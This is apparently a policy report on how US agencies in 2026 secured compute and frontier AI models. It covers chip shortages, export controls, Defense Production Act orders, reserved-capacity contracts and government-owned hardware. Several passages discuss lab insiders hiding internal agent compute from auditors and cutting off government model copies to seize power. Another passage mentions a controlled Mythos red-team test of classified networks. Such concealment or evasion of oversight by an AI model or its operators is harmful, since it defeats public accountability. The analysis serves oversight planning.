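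The NSA's position in May looked like this:

| | Permission | Suitable chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newest models | No, because OpenAI's Pentagon contract left out the NSA | Too few |
| Anthropic's Mythos | Yes, by a White House exception | Yes, though older ones |

The NSA had no contract for OpenAI's models and lacked the chips to run them properly on its classified network. Solving only one of these problems would not have helped. The Times mentioned a missing contract only for the NSA, so chips may have been the only serious obstacle at the CIA.

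The NSA had much less trouble with the terms that had wrecked Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon. Officials said a classified contract between the company and the government was nearly final. It left out the phrase "any lawful use" and barred the agency from using the model on Americans' data. The law already restricts NSA and CIA spying on Americans, so the agencies gave up little by agreeing. Intelligence officials hoped the contract would lead to a similar one with OpenAI.

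The agencies could also get around the shortage by doing some work on their ordinary networks, where they could use the same commercial data centers as everyone else. Former intelligence officials warned that this could expose secrets. An analyst can ask a model on an ordinary network to explain a programming language, but not to search intercepted messages. The shortage therefore mattered most for the secret work that distinguishes these agencies from other users.

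### Agencies waiting for instructions

Civilian agencies had a different problem in June. Their technology leaders told reporters that the White House had given them no clear direction on how to get Mythos and use it on their networks (Kelley and DiMolfetta 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*).

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian federal networks, got Mythos Preview around June 10. A week later it still lacked clear guidance, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. By then the model had existed for about two months, and the NSA had been using it for most of that time. The two-month delay mattered because CISA is an obvious user for a model that finds security flaws.

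Without guidance, an official has good reason to wait before using such a model on a live government system, because it could break something and someone would have to answer for that. Officials might also need to know which data the model may access and whether the Pentagon's label affects a civilian agency, and more chips wouldn't resolve any of these issues.

CISA could still run short of compute later, but in mid-June it may not have got far enough to find out.

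### Nineteen days without two models

On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Export controls normally affect foreign users, but American agencies also lost access to a model because of this order.

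Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to two unnamed people cited by DiMolfetta. One said some analysts learned of it on a Friday. The other said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. Mythos Preview does seem to have remained available after the order, since CISA had full access to it several days later.

The NSA's red teams, which attack the agency's own systems to find weaknesses, got their authority to use Mythos through Project Glasswing, according to a US official whose account the Economist's defence editor posted on X. So they had been relying on a company's early-access programme for work the government considered important. A contract in the NSA's own name might have protected their access better, though perhaps not against an order from another part of the government.

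Chips weren't the limit here. The order didn't remove any hardware, and twice as many machines wouldn't have brought Mythos 5 back. The NSA had also been using Mythos models for real work. Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The official who spoke to the Economist's editor said Warner had misunderstood and the work was a controlled test of internal networks. Even if the official was right, the agency had enough compute for a serious test.

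On July 1, the Commerce Department gave permission to turn both models back on (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). The 19-day interruption was short compared with the time it takes to build a data center, but it would use up most of a 30-day period for testing a new model. Agencies also learned that they could lose a model overnight, which might make them reluctant to build important work around one supplier.

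### The supply-chain label in court

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic outlasted all of this. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's main designation 2–1. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

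The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Any laboratory that updates its own models can influence them to some degree, so the same reasoning could apply to other companies that have disputes with the Pentagon. The reasoning also supports keeping copies of models on government hardware, where a company can't change them without the government's help.

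Some agencies still use Anthropic's models despite the label. Axios reported in April that the military was expanding its use of the company's tools while arguing in court that they were a threat. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that making policy through contracts gives great power to whichever agency negotiates them, and that other agencies then look for exceptions. The NSA's use of Mythos began as such an exception. Wiles granted it, and she or a successor could presumably withdraw it just as easily.

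### What became of the $9 billion

By early December 2026, the public still couldn't tell whether Congress had approved the money for chips. The request was secret from the start, and it could have gone through Congress in more than one way.

In July, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) announced that its version of the annual intelligence authorization bill significantly increased funding for the use of frontier models in intelligence and cyber work, but gave no amount. The amounts in the Senate version are in a classified schedule available to members of Congress but not to the public, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

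In April, the administration disclosed its request of $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program, the only large figure that is public. Nine billion dollars would be 11% of that. The $9 billion could be part of the request, an addition to it, or money for a different year. An authorization bill only approves spending, and Congress provides the money in separate appropriations bills.

The Senate bill would add new rules that could delay agencies' permission to use AI. One section would require intelligence agencies to stop using any AI system found to have generated sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent, until someone added safeguards or fixed the model. Another would require the director of national intelligence to report novel uses of AI to Congress before agencies deploy them. Both rules have sensible aims, but an agency could get its new chips and then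 have to wait for a model it is allowed to run on them.

The money might instead have been in the $87.6 billion emergency spending request that the White House sent to Congress on June 24. CSIS's *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* attributes only about a third of it to the war with Iran, which left room for other priorities. The request included $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", according to Breaking Defense's *White House sends $87.6B supplemental to Congress, with $67B for defense* (2026), but that is too little to cover the whole $9 billion. The $12.1 billion for "other classified programs" listed in DefenseScoop's *Trump budget supplemental includes billions for munitions, emerging tech* (2026) is large enough, but nobody has publicly connected it with the chips.

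The same request shows that ordinary military commands also had a money problem. According to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026), they mostly buy AI software from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, and the war had drained those accounts. Lackey found no dedicated money for AI software in the request, three weeks after the president had ordered the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. He acknowledged that his company, Onebrief, sells such software, so he had a reason to stress the gap. His account of where the money comes from is still plausible, and extra chips wouldn't help a command that can't pay for the software.

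Suppliers acted without waiting for Congress. Amazon offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, according to *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026). Credits make computing cheaper, but an agency can spend them on new chips only where Amazon has already installed some. Companies also announced new government data centers, including those described in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) and *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026).

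The chip shortage on classified networks has probably eased since May, because the $800 million should have bought some capacity by now, but the amount is secret. The sites that companies announced in July and August are unlikely to have added much by December, because secure buildings take a long time to build.

### Which limit mattered most

| Episode | What was limiting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
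| Plan to give Mythos to 120 organisations, April | White House approval; officials also feared a compute shortage | Unnamed officials; Anthropic publicly denied the shortage |
| Newest ChatGPT on classified networks, May | Chips and suitable data centers | Unnamed current and former officials |
| OpenAI's models at the NSA, May | Chips and a contract | Unnamed officials |
| Mythos at civilian agencies, June | Guidance from the White House | Unnamed agency staff |
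| Withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Permission | Public order; unnamed people on the effect at the NSA |
| AI software for military commands, July | Money in operating accounts | An executive who sells such software, citing budget figures |
| Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, February onwards | Permission, with exceptions | Court rulings and public statements |

Some kind of permission was a limit in five of the seven episodes, and chips were a limit in at least two. These counts don't show which was the bigger problem, because the episodes differed too much in how long they lasted and how many agencies they affected. The export controls lasted 19 days. If a classified data center takes 18 months to build, a chip shortage that can't end until it is finished lasts almost 30 times as long. The shortage also affected several agencies at once.

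The public record is probably also biased toward disputes over permission, which become public through orders, lawsuits and angry testimony. A lack of chips on a secret network produces none of these, and there may have been other shortages that nobody leaked.

The leaks could have been biased in the other direction, because officials who wanted $9 billion had a reason to tell reporters how badly they needed it. Ynetnews' *Not tanks or jets* credits the story to both The Information and the New York Times, which is reassuring, but both relied on current and former officials, some of whom could have been the same people. Lehane's letter to Congress doesn't add independent support, since he cited press reports of the shortage. Steven Cheung, a White House spokesman, complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but didn't specifically deny that the agencies were short of chips. The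 physical explanation is also easy to believe, because the need for power, cooling and separate buildings doesn't depend on anyone's claims.

The causes of delay depended largely on the kind of network. On ordinary networks, an agency can use a laboratory's own servers or a commercial cloud, and the known delays came from missing guidance, orders and budgets. On classified networks, an agency needs the right chips in an approved building, and these were in short supply. An adviser should have told CISA in June to press the White House for instructions, and the CIA in May to order hardware and look for models that ran on what it already had.

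Most of the permission problems also came from the government. The White House opposed the wider release, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls, and the Pentagon applied the label. Anthropic refused the military's terms, and OpenAI had no contract with the NSA. But a law requiring companies to offer their models would have prevented only some of the delays.

None of these episodes is a good test of whether a government could keep up with the insiders at a laboratory, because the agencies were still trying to get a model or to run one somewhere secure. No public account describes an agency that had the model, the right building and enough staff, but lacked the compute to run the thousands more AI agents it wanted. The April worry came closest, but it concerned Anthropic's chips.

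## Reserved shares of company compute and guarantees of capacity

A government can get more compute most quickly by claiming some that a company already runs. The White House made such a claim informally in April when it objected to wider Mythos access, because officials wanted to be served first. A government could make a formal claim under emergency law or through a contract that reserves capacity in advance.

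### Priority in an emergency

The Trump administration took up the idea in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which included the goal to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national ..." (quoted in Defense One, 2025). According to MeriTalk, the plan urges the Defense Department to make agreements with cloud companies and other private firms, which presumably can decline. Defense One's claim that the plan "grants" the department this access is too strong. Neither the Pentagon nor the cloud companies seem to have published such an agreement since.

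These agreements would apply in a war or national emergency, but a laboratory's insiders could gain a lead in peacetime. They would also secure chips but no model to run on them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models run on rented hardware, so the Pentagon would need separate agreements with the laboratory and its cloud provider, whereas Google could supply both the model and the chips.

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) also calls for spot and forward markets in compute, like those for commodities. In a forward contract, the buyer and seller agree on the quantity, price and delivery date in advance. The administration meant these markets for start-ups and academics, but an agency could also use a forward contract to secure chips for the weeks when it expects to test a new model.

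### How a rated order works

The government can also compel companies to serve it first. Title I of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. The Commerce Department runs this priority system for most of industry.

Suppose the Pentagon wants inference equal to 5,000 chips for all of March. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, its order to the company must include a priority rating, the symbol of an approved defence program, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is binding. "As soon as possible" doesn't count as a date. The company has 15 working days to answer an order with the ordinary rating, DO, and ten for the higher rating, DX. In an emergency, the deadline can be as short as six hours.

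The company has to accept a rated order even if it has promised the same chips to other customers. It has to delay their work as much as necessary to meet the delivery date, and it can't charge the Pentagon more than it would charge a comparable customer. If it can't meet the date, it has to offer the earliest one it can. A laboratory that rents its chips passes the rating on to its cloud provider, which then has the same duty. DX orders come before DO orders, but a new DO order can't disrupt a rated order the company has already accepted. If three agencies want the same chips in the same week, the one that ordered first is in the best position.

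An agency can't use a rated order to get more than it needs, or to get it sooner than it needs it, so rated orders suit a single urgent job better than a standing reserve. For a reserve, the government could use its separate power to allocate materials, services and facilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) set out procedures for using that power. Companies generally have to comply with allocation orders too, according to eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*. One type, called a set-aside, makes a company hold back capacity for rated orders that haven't arrived yet, which is very close to a reserved share of compute.

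Before using the Defense Production Act to control the civilian market for a material, the president has to find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting that market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Act doesn't let the government take the chips themselves. Congress let the original power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

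### Whether the Act reaches frontier models

Cloud computing probably falls under the Act. Commerce's system covers all goods and services that the rules don't assign to another department, according to a related regulation reproduced by Lexaris. Commerce can't apply its rules to certain communications services. A cloud company might claim that exemption, but running a model for a customer looks more like data processing than carrying a phone call. The rules assign energy to the Department of Energy, so a data center that needs more electricity to fill a rated order may depend on a second department.

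The government would have a much harder time claiming capacity on an internal model. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company may reject a rated order for an item it provides only for its own use if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders at least up to the amount it sold. The government could therefore claim a great deal of capacity on a model with millions of customers, but perhaps none on an unreleased model that only the laboratory's own agents use. The unreleased model matters most to anyone worried about insiders. Lawyers could argue about whether a new version counts as a new item, and Commerce can direct a company to accept the order anyway, but the company would have a reasonable case to take to court.

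The company's usage rules raise a similar problem. In February the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to change Anthropic's terms of service, and *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* says it still isn't clear how the Act could have applied. The regulations let a supplier refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its ban on use in autonomous weapons was one of those terms.

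Even a successful order may soon lose its value. The same essay calls compelled access to an existing model a "depreciating asset", because competitors may overtake that version within a quarter. An agency would have to keep placing new orders, and the company could object to each one. Wilfully ignoring a priority order is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier laboratory, but its executives might take the prison term more seriously.

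### A law close to expiry

On December 5, 2026, the Defense Production Act was in force but due to expire in six days. Congress had extended it from January 30 to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), then extended it to December 11.

The Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. One lapse lasted from October 1990 to August 1991, which included all the fighting in the Gulf War, and another ended in November 2025. A few sections never expire, including the one on voluntary agreements with industry. Several laboratories could use that section to plan a shared reserve for the government, with some protection from antitrust law.

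The main bill to renew the Act, H.R. 7688, would extend it to September 2031 but might make it less useful for AI. The president can currently use priority orders whenever he considers them necessary for national defence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let him use them only to deal with a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. A version submitted as an amendment to the bill's text before the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would also limit government control over the civilian distribution of any material to one year, with a possible 180-day extension.

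The bill would still allow the wartime priority that the Action Plan describes, but it would be a poor basis for routine work such as testing every new model. However, presidents often declare national emergencies, so the new condition might be easier to meet than it sounds.

Of the 2026 proposals, OpenAI's June blueprint comes closest to reserving company compute. It recommends that CAISI have access to classified computing for its tests, possibly through formal agreements with commercial providers, but doesn't specify how much. Since a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the testing deadline, a company that supplied CAISI's compute would benefit from supplying too little. One fix would be to pause the testing period whenever the company delivers less compute than it promised.

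A new Pentagon programme to reserve compute might have to wait, because the stopgap law bars the Pentagon until December 11 from starting projects that had no funding in fiscal 2026, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The Defense Production Act also lets the government finance private capacity through loans and purchase commitments. Trump used this part of the Act for petroleum in October, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). A company might accept similar help with a data center in return for reserving part of it for the government.

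### Chips, shares and ratios

A contract can avoid many of the Act's problems because the company agrees to the terms before anyone needs the compute. The hardest term to write is how much compute the company must provide.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000,000 chips. It uses 200,000 for internal agents, 300,000 for training and experiments, and 450,000 for customers. It promises the remaining 50,000 to the government, which then has one chip for every four that run the laboratory's own agents. The contract could state that promise as 50,000 chips, as 5% of the company's total, or as a ratio of one to four. All three are worth the same on the day the two sides sign, but they diverge if the laboratory triples the number of chips running its agents:

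| Promise to the government | Today | Agents use 600,000 chips, total still 1,000,000 | Agents use 600,000 chips, total grows to 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 chips | 50,000 (1 to 4) | 50,000 (1 to 12) | 50,000 (1 to 12) |
| 5% of all chips | 50,000 (1 to 4) | 50,000 (1 to 12) | 100,000 (1 to 6) |
| One chip for every four running internal agents | 50,000 (1 to 4) | 150,000 (1 to 4) | 150,000 (1 to 4) |

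If the contract reserves a fixed number of chips, the government's position relative to the company can get three times worse without anyone breaking the contract. If the two sides make independent attempts at the same task, in proportion to their chips, the government's chance of getting the best result falls from one in five to one in 13. Reserving a share of the company's total compute gives the government more chips as the company grows. But that amount doesn't change when the company moves chips from customers to its own agents, which is the change that people worried about insiders would most want to catch.

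Only the ratio keeps up, but it is expensive for the laboratory. If the total stays at 1,000,000 and agents use 600,000, the government's 150,000 leaves 250,000 chips for customers, training and experiments, down from 750,000. The laboratory would probably choose to run fewer agents instead. If *T* is its total number of chips, *U* the number it needs for other work and *r* the government's ratio, the most it can use for agents is

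(*T* − *U*) / (1 + *r*)

If 350,000 chips go to other work and the rest are split one to four, the government gets 130,000 and agents get 520,000. Reserving one chip for the government for every four used internally discourages insiders from pulling far ahead, but it also gives them a reason to hide how many they use.

The contract could promise tokens instead of chips. At the rate of the hypothetical server described earlier, 50,000 chips produce about 2.2 trillion tokens a day. If the next model needs twice as many chips per token, a company that promised tokens has to find another 50,000 chips, while a company that promised chips delivers half as many tokens. If the next model also uses ten times as many tokens per task, the government gets a tenth as many tasks done per token. A ratio handles these changes better because the compute needed per task rises equally for both sides, as long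 as they run the same model.

The ratio's main drawback for the government is its cost. At a hypothetical price of $3 per chip-hour, 50,000 chips cost about $1.3 billion a year and 150,000 cost about $3.9 billion. If a laboratory starts using more agents, an agency can't easily triple its payment to maintain the ratio. A compromise would be to buy a fixed minimum of capacity and pay a smaller fee for the option to expand up to the one-to-four ratio. The government would then need the larger sum only if it used the option.

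### The other terms

Reserved chips are of little use to the government if it has to run last year's model on them. The contract should give the government each new model when the company's own agents get it, along with the software and settings that make it work well. Otherwise the company could use an unreleased model internally for three months while honouring a one-to-four ratio on the public model.

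A guarantee should also specify when the chips are available. An average of 50,000 chips could mean 100,000 at night and none during the working day. Defenders facing a cyberattack might need the full amount within minutes, while a team testing a model can usually wait a day.

Security limits what the government can do with the reserve. Chips in an ordinary commercial data center would mostly help with unclassified work, such as checking public software for flaws. The company's staff might also be able to read the government's requests, which would be a serious problem if an agency were investigating the company. The contract would need to restrict who can see those requests.

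When the government claims its reserved chips, the company has to take them from other uses. Without instructions, it would probably protect its own research and cut off the customers who pay least. The contract could require the company to cut off its internal agents first and hospitals and emergency services last.

Cloud companies usually refund part of the fee when service fails, but a refund may not deter a laboratory from withholding compute. If an hour on a chip costs the government $3 and is worth $10 to the laboratory's research, the laboratory gains by keeping the chip and paying the refund. A penalty in compute would be a stronger deterrent. If the government received 20% less compute than it was owed, the laboratory would have to run 20% fewer internal agents until it made up the difference.

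### Metering internal use

A ratio needs a definition of internal use, and a narrow definition is easy to get around. If it counts only agents directed by staff, a laboratory can move 100,000 chips' worth of their work into an automated process and call it training. That would reduce the government's share by 25,000 chips. Some of this work, such as generating training data, is also hard to classify.

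A broader definition would count every chip as internal unless the laboratory could show that an outside customer had paid to use it or that the government was using it. In the example, 500,000 chips would count as internal, so the ratio of government chips to internal chips would be 50,000 to 500,000, or one to ten. The laboratory would then gain nothing by relabelling its agents as training. It could still invent customers or sell to a friendly company, so auditors would have to check who the large buyers were.

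The job logs that Dean and Larsen proposed would provide most of the data. Auditors could compare them with cloud providers' bills and with electricity use. But electricity use shows only how heavily the chips are used, not which jobs they run, and a hidden job on 10,000 chips, enough for 125,000 agents in the earlier example, would change the total by only about 1%.

Random checks could help detect falsely labelled jobs. If 1% of jobs carry a false label, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. This works only if the logs include those jobs and inspectors can recognise a false label.

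The technical tools are better suited to honest companies than to dishonest ones. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways of monitoring inference, verifying it and enforcing rules on it. Fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology, but their readiness depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state running the model. A laboratory isn't a state, but it knows its own systems far better than any inspector does, and it could misstate both which model it was running and how much it was running it.

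OpenAI's blueprint would have an outside auditor check large developers once a year. It also proposes that independent experts periodically assess powerful models used inside the company. Both would help, but internal use has been growing too fast to set a ratio from yearly figures, so monthly figures would be better. To protect research secrets, the auditor could give the government only the ratio and keep the logs confidential.

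These measures would make a large and lasting diversion much harder, because more people would have to help conceal it, including some at the cloud provider. They would not reliably catch a small group determined to hide a few thousand chips.

### Reserve planes and priority calls

The US military has reserved private capacity for decades through the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Airlines promise aircraft and crews for emergencies, and in return can compete for the Pentagon's peacetime transport business. The planes carry ordinary passengers and cargo until the military calls them up, and the airlines operate them even then. The military has activated the fleet three times, for the Gulf War, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the 2021 evacuation from Kabul. The first activation continued while the Defense Production Act had lapsed, which is a good reason to have contracts in place before a crisis.

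The arrangement would suit a sudden need for compute, such as a large cyberattack. It avoids idle equipment and keeps the people who know how to run it in charge. But aircraft are easy to count, and an airline has little to gain by having more of them than the air force. A plane also stays useful for decades, so the military doesn't need to ask for the newest model every few months.

Priority telephone service works without reserved capacity. In the United States, the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service moves officials' calls ahead of the public's when networks are congested. Officials generally get the next free line, and they rarely wait long because calls are short and few callers have priority.

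Single requests to a model are also short, so an official with a question could go to the front of the queue with almost no delay for anyone else. Ten thousand agents working for a month would instead occupy capacity the whole time. Neither precedent is much help with a permanent one-to-four ratio, which would be a continuous claim on the company's hardware and need its own budget.

### Lost research and idle chips

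Every chip reserved for the government is one fewer for customers and research. If a company's compute grows about fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, giving up 5% of its chips would set its compute back about two weeks, and giving up 15% would set it back about six weeks. That delay is modest if every leading laboratory accepts it, but a company that had to accept it alone would have good reason to complain.

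How the government gets the chips may matter more than how many it takes. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* imagines a government that keeps coercing a laboratory. Staff work less hard, senior researchers leave and investors become wary, until the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier. This thought experiment is probably somewhat pessimistic, but it is a reason to prefer paid contracts with settled terms over repeated emergency orders.

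Idle chips are a more practical worry. If the government used only a fifth of its 50,000 chips on average, leaving the other 40,000 idle would waste more than $1 billion a year at $3 per chip-hour. Letting the company borrow them for work it can pause, such as experiments that regularly save their progress, would avoid most of that waste. But the company shouldn't use them for its own agents, because the government's reserve would then widen the gap it was meant to narrow.

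### Who can turn it off

A company that runs the government's copies on its own machines can also stop them. It may have good reasons, such as a stolen account or a dangerous flaw in the model. But it could also stop them during a contract dispute or because its executives don't like what an agency is finding.

Several clauses would reduce the risk of the government losing service. The contract could require the company to give 90 days' notice before ending service over a dispute. It could also require the company to stop its own copies of the model if it stopped the government's because of a flaw, which would discourage false alarms. The cloud provider could sign the contract too and agree to keep the reserved chips running. The government could also divide its reserve equally among three laboratories, so that it would lose only a third if one stopped service.

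The government would also have to limit its own orders. The 19-day loss of Mythos 5 in June began with a Commerce Department order, and no promise by Anthropic could have prevented that loss. Future orders would need to exempt agencies with reserved capacity.

These clauses would constrain a company that cares about its contracts and reputation, but they would do little to stop executives who were trying to seize power. Cutting off the government's copies would be one of their first moves, and a lawsuit would come too late. To guard against this, the government would need a copy of the model on hardware the company can't reach.

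## Government-owned and public compute

If a model runs on a government's own machines with no internet connection, its developer can't switch it off remotely. The government still needs the developer to hand over a copy of the model. It also has to pay for the machines, keep them in use and replace them as they age.

### Why compute doesn't keep like oil

Strategic compute, the idea Lehane put to Congress in May 2026, is a plan for this kind of hardware. He wanted dedicated capacity in place before anyone needed it, so the government could run a frontier model as soon as one became available. He also asked Congress to think beyond a one-time funding request. He didn't propose a size, a budget or an operator.

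The United States created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve after the oil embargo of 1973–74. It stores crude oil in salt caverns near the Gulf of Mexico and releases it when supplies fail. Lehane conceded that there are "distinctions" between oil and compute, but didn't say what they were. The biggest is that the government can build up a stock of oil over ten years and release it in a few months, but it can't save a chip's idle hours for later use.

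Idle chips are expensive because almost all of a chip's cost comes before anyone switches it on. IFP put the cost of building a data center in 2024 at about $45,000 per H100, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity adds only about 5%, so leaving a chip off for a year saves about $560. A government would pay about $1.35 per hour of use if it ran the chip all year, but nearly $16 if it saved the chip for emergencies and used it 30 days a year.

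Chips held in reserve also lose value. Nvidia typically releases a new chip every year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. At Epoch AI's rate of 49% more performance per dollar each year, computing power that costs $45,000 today will cost about $30,000 in one year and $9,000 in four. If a government with a steady budget replaced a quarter of its chips every year, its total computing power would grow by about 49% a year. OpenAI's has been growing about fourfold a year, so even a regularly upgraded reserve would shrink relative to OpenAI's computing power by a factor of about 2.7 each year.

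The comparison with oil works better for the supply disruptions that Lehane mentioned. If a war stopped shipments of new chips from Taiwan, the chips already installed would keep working for years, whereas oil can be burned only once. But this is true of every AI chip in the country, so it is a good reason to have data centers at home and a weaker one for a special government reserve.

A compute reserve therefore has to be in constant use, on work that is easy to interrupt. On ordinary days it could search federal software for flaws or run scientific simulations that save their progress every hour. In an emergency, its operators would pause those jobs and hand over the chips within minutes. Searching for flaws also comes close to storing compute, because if agents find a flaw and staff fix it in a quiet month, nobody has to find it during an attack.

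Keeping chips busy is harder on a classified network. A commercial cloud can sell its spare hours to anyone, but a classified data center can offer them only to people with clearances. Those people could bring in unclassified work, but someone would have to review the results before releasing them from the network.

### The machine at Los Alamos

Lehane's example of strategic compute done well was Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. It dates from 2024 and has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper superchips. In its first year, researchers used it for open science such as materials and disease research. It moved to a classified network in 2025 and was running OpenAI's o3 by August, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats.

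At the earlier hypothetical rate of eight chips per hundred agents, Venado could run 32,000 agents. The real number would be lower, because its chips have less memory than the ones in that example and are also used for other scientific work. It would still be a lot of agents for a few groups of scientists. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 660 times as many H100-equivalents as Venado has.

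Lehane called o3 the "then-frontier" model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before Los Alamos made its announcement. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, the agreement only committed the company to installing o1 "or another o-series model", so it could have kept that promise for years with a model that was far out of date.

Under the same agreement, Venado is shared among researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The agreement gives CAISI, CISA and the NSA no right to use it. Venado shows that an AI laboratory will put a closed model on government hardware, but it wouldn't have helped most of the agencies that were short of compute in 2026.

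### Clouds for secret work

Most agencies don't own a supercomputer. They rent space in classified clouds that companies run for them.

AI labs have put closed models in these clouds for some time. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), agencies were already using custom versions of Claude in classified environments when the company announced them. Microsoft (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 reached its Secret and Top Secret clouds in January 2026, about five weeks after the model's public release. Oracle also offers models from xAI and other suppliers in its Top Secret regions, according to Intelligence Community News' *OCI Gen AI available in Oracle’s Top Secret Classified regions*.

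The Pentagon's agreements of May 1, 2026 gave it a wider choice of AI companies for classified work. They covered seven companies according to Martin (2026), *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, and eight according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). So, apart from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, laboratories have generally been willing to do this work. But later that month the newest ChatGPT needed chips that the spy agencies' classified networks mostly lacked, a shortage that a laboratory's willingness couldn't fix.

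Amazon plans the largest addition. In late 2025 it announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for its Top Secret and Secret regions and for GovCloud, which is for sensitive but unclassified work. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, that is enough power for 650,000 chips. Current Nvidia chips do the work of a little more than two H100s each, so the total would be around 1.5 million H100-equivalents, close to all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

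An agency with even a tenth of this capacity could run a frontier model on a very large scale. But Amazon's $50 billion figure is an upper limit, and some of the capacity will go to ordinary supercomputing. Construction was due to start in 2026, although MeriTalk noted that Amazon gave no locations or detailed schedule. If OpenAI's compute keeps quadrupling every year, the whole programme will equal only about 5% of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2027.

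Any agency that can pay may use Amazon's government cloud, and agencies may soon be able to reserve a set amount of capacity. In October, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, invited agencies, national laboratories, universities and contractors to learn how to reserve capacity in its new supercomputing "pods". For a full capacity guarantee, an agency would need both a reservation and an AI developer's promise to provide a current model for those chips.

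Amazon's credits for the intelligence agencies are less useful for AI than they sound. According to Amazon, agencies can earn up to $1 billion in credits until October 2030 by moving existing systems to its cloud. That is about $230 million a year across all the agencies, and moving an old personnel database can earn credits as easily as starting an AI project, as long as the workload is "qualified". An agency that moved everything to Amazon would mostly trade dependence on its current vendors for dependence on Amazon, although Amazon presents the credits as a way out of "rigid vendor lock-in".

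CoreWeave, which rents chips to leading AI laboratories, announced a classified cloud with the defence contractor Leidos in July 2026. It plans to install the same software it uses commercially in data centers approved for the most sensitive intelligence (CoreWeave, 2026). Laboratories that already run their models on that software might need less work to move them there. But the companies gave no size, opening date or list of models, and wrote that the amount of compute would depend partly on what Congress funds. Constantin described clearance, rather than chips, as the constraint. That is probably right for CoreWeave, which has plenty of chips, but less so for the intelligence agencies.

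A laboratory can't access its model on a classified cloud, but a company still runs the building. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so the cloud provider isn't always independent of the laboratory. A government worried about insiders would want its own staff to be able to operate the site, at least for a few weeks.

### Machines built for science

The biggest public AI machines in the United States belong to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two systems for Argonne National Laboratory: Equinox, which was due in 2026 with 10,000 Blackwell chips, and Solstice, which would have 100,000. Before Solstice was built, Ian Buck of Nvidia described it as using Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. A third system,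 Lux, will have about 10,000 AMD chips at Oak Ridge, according to the supercomputing specialist Lockwood.

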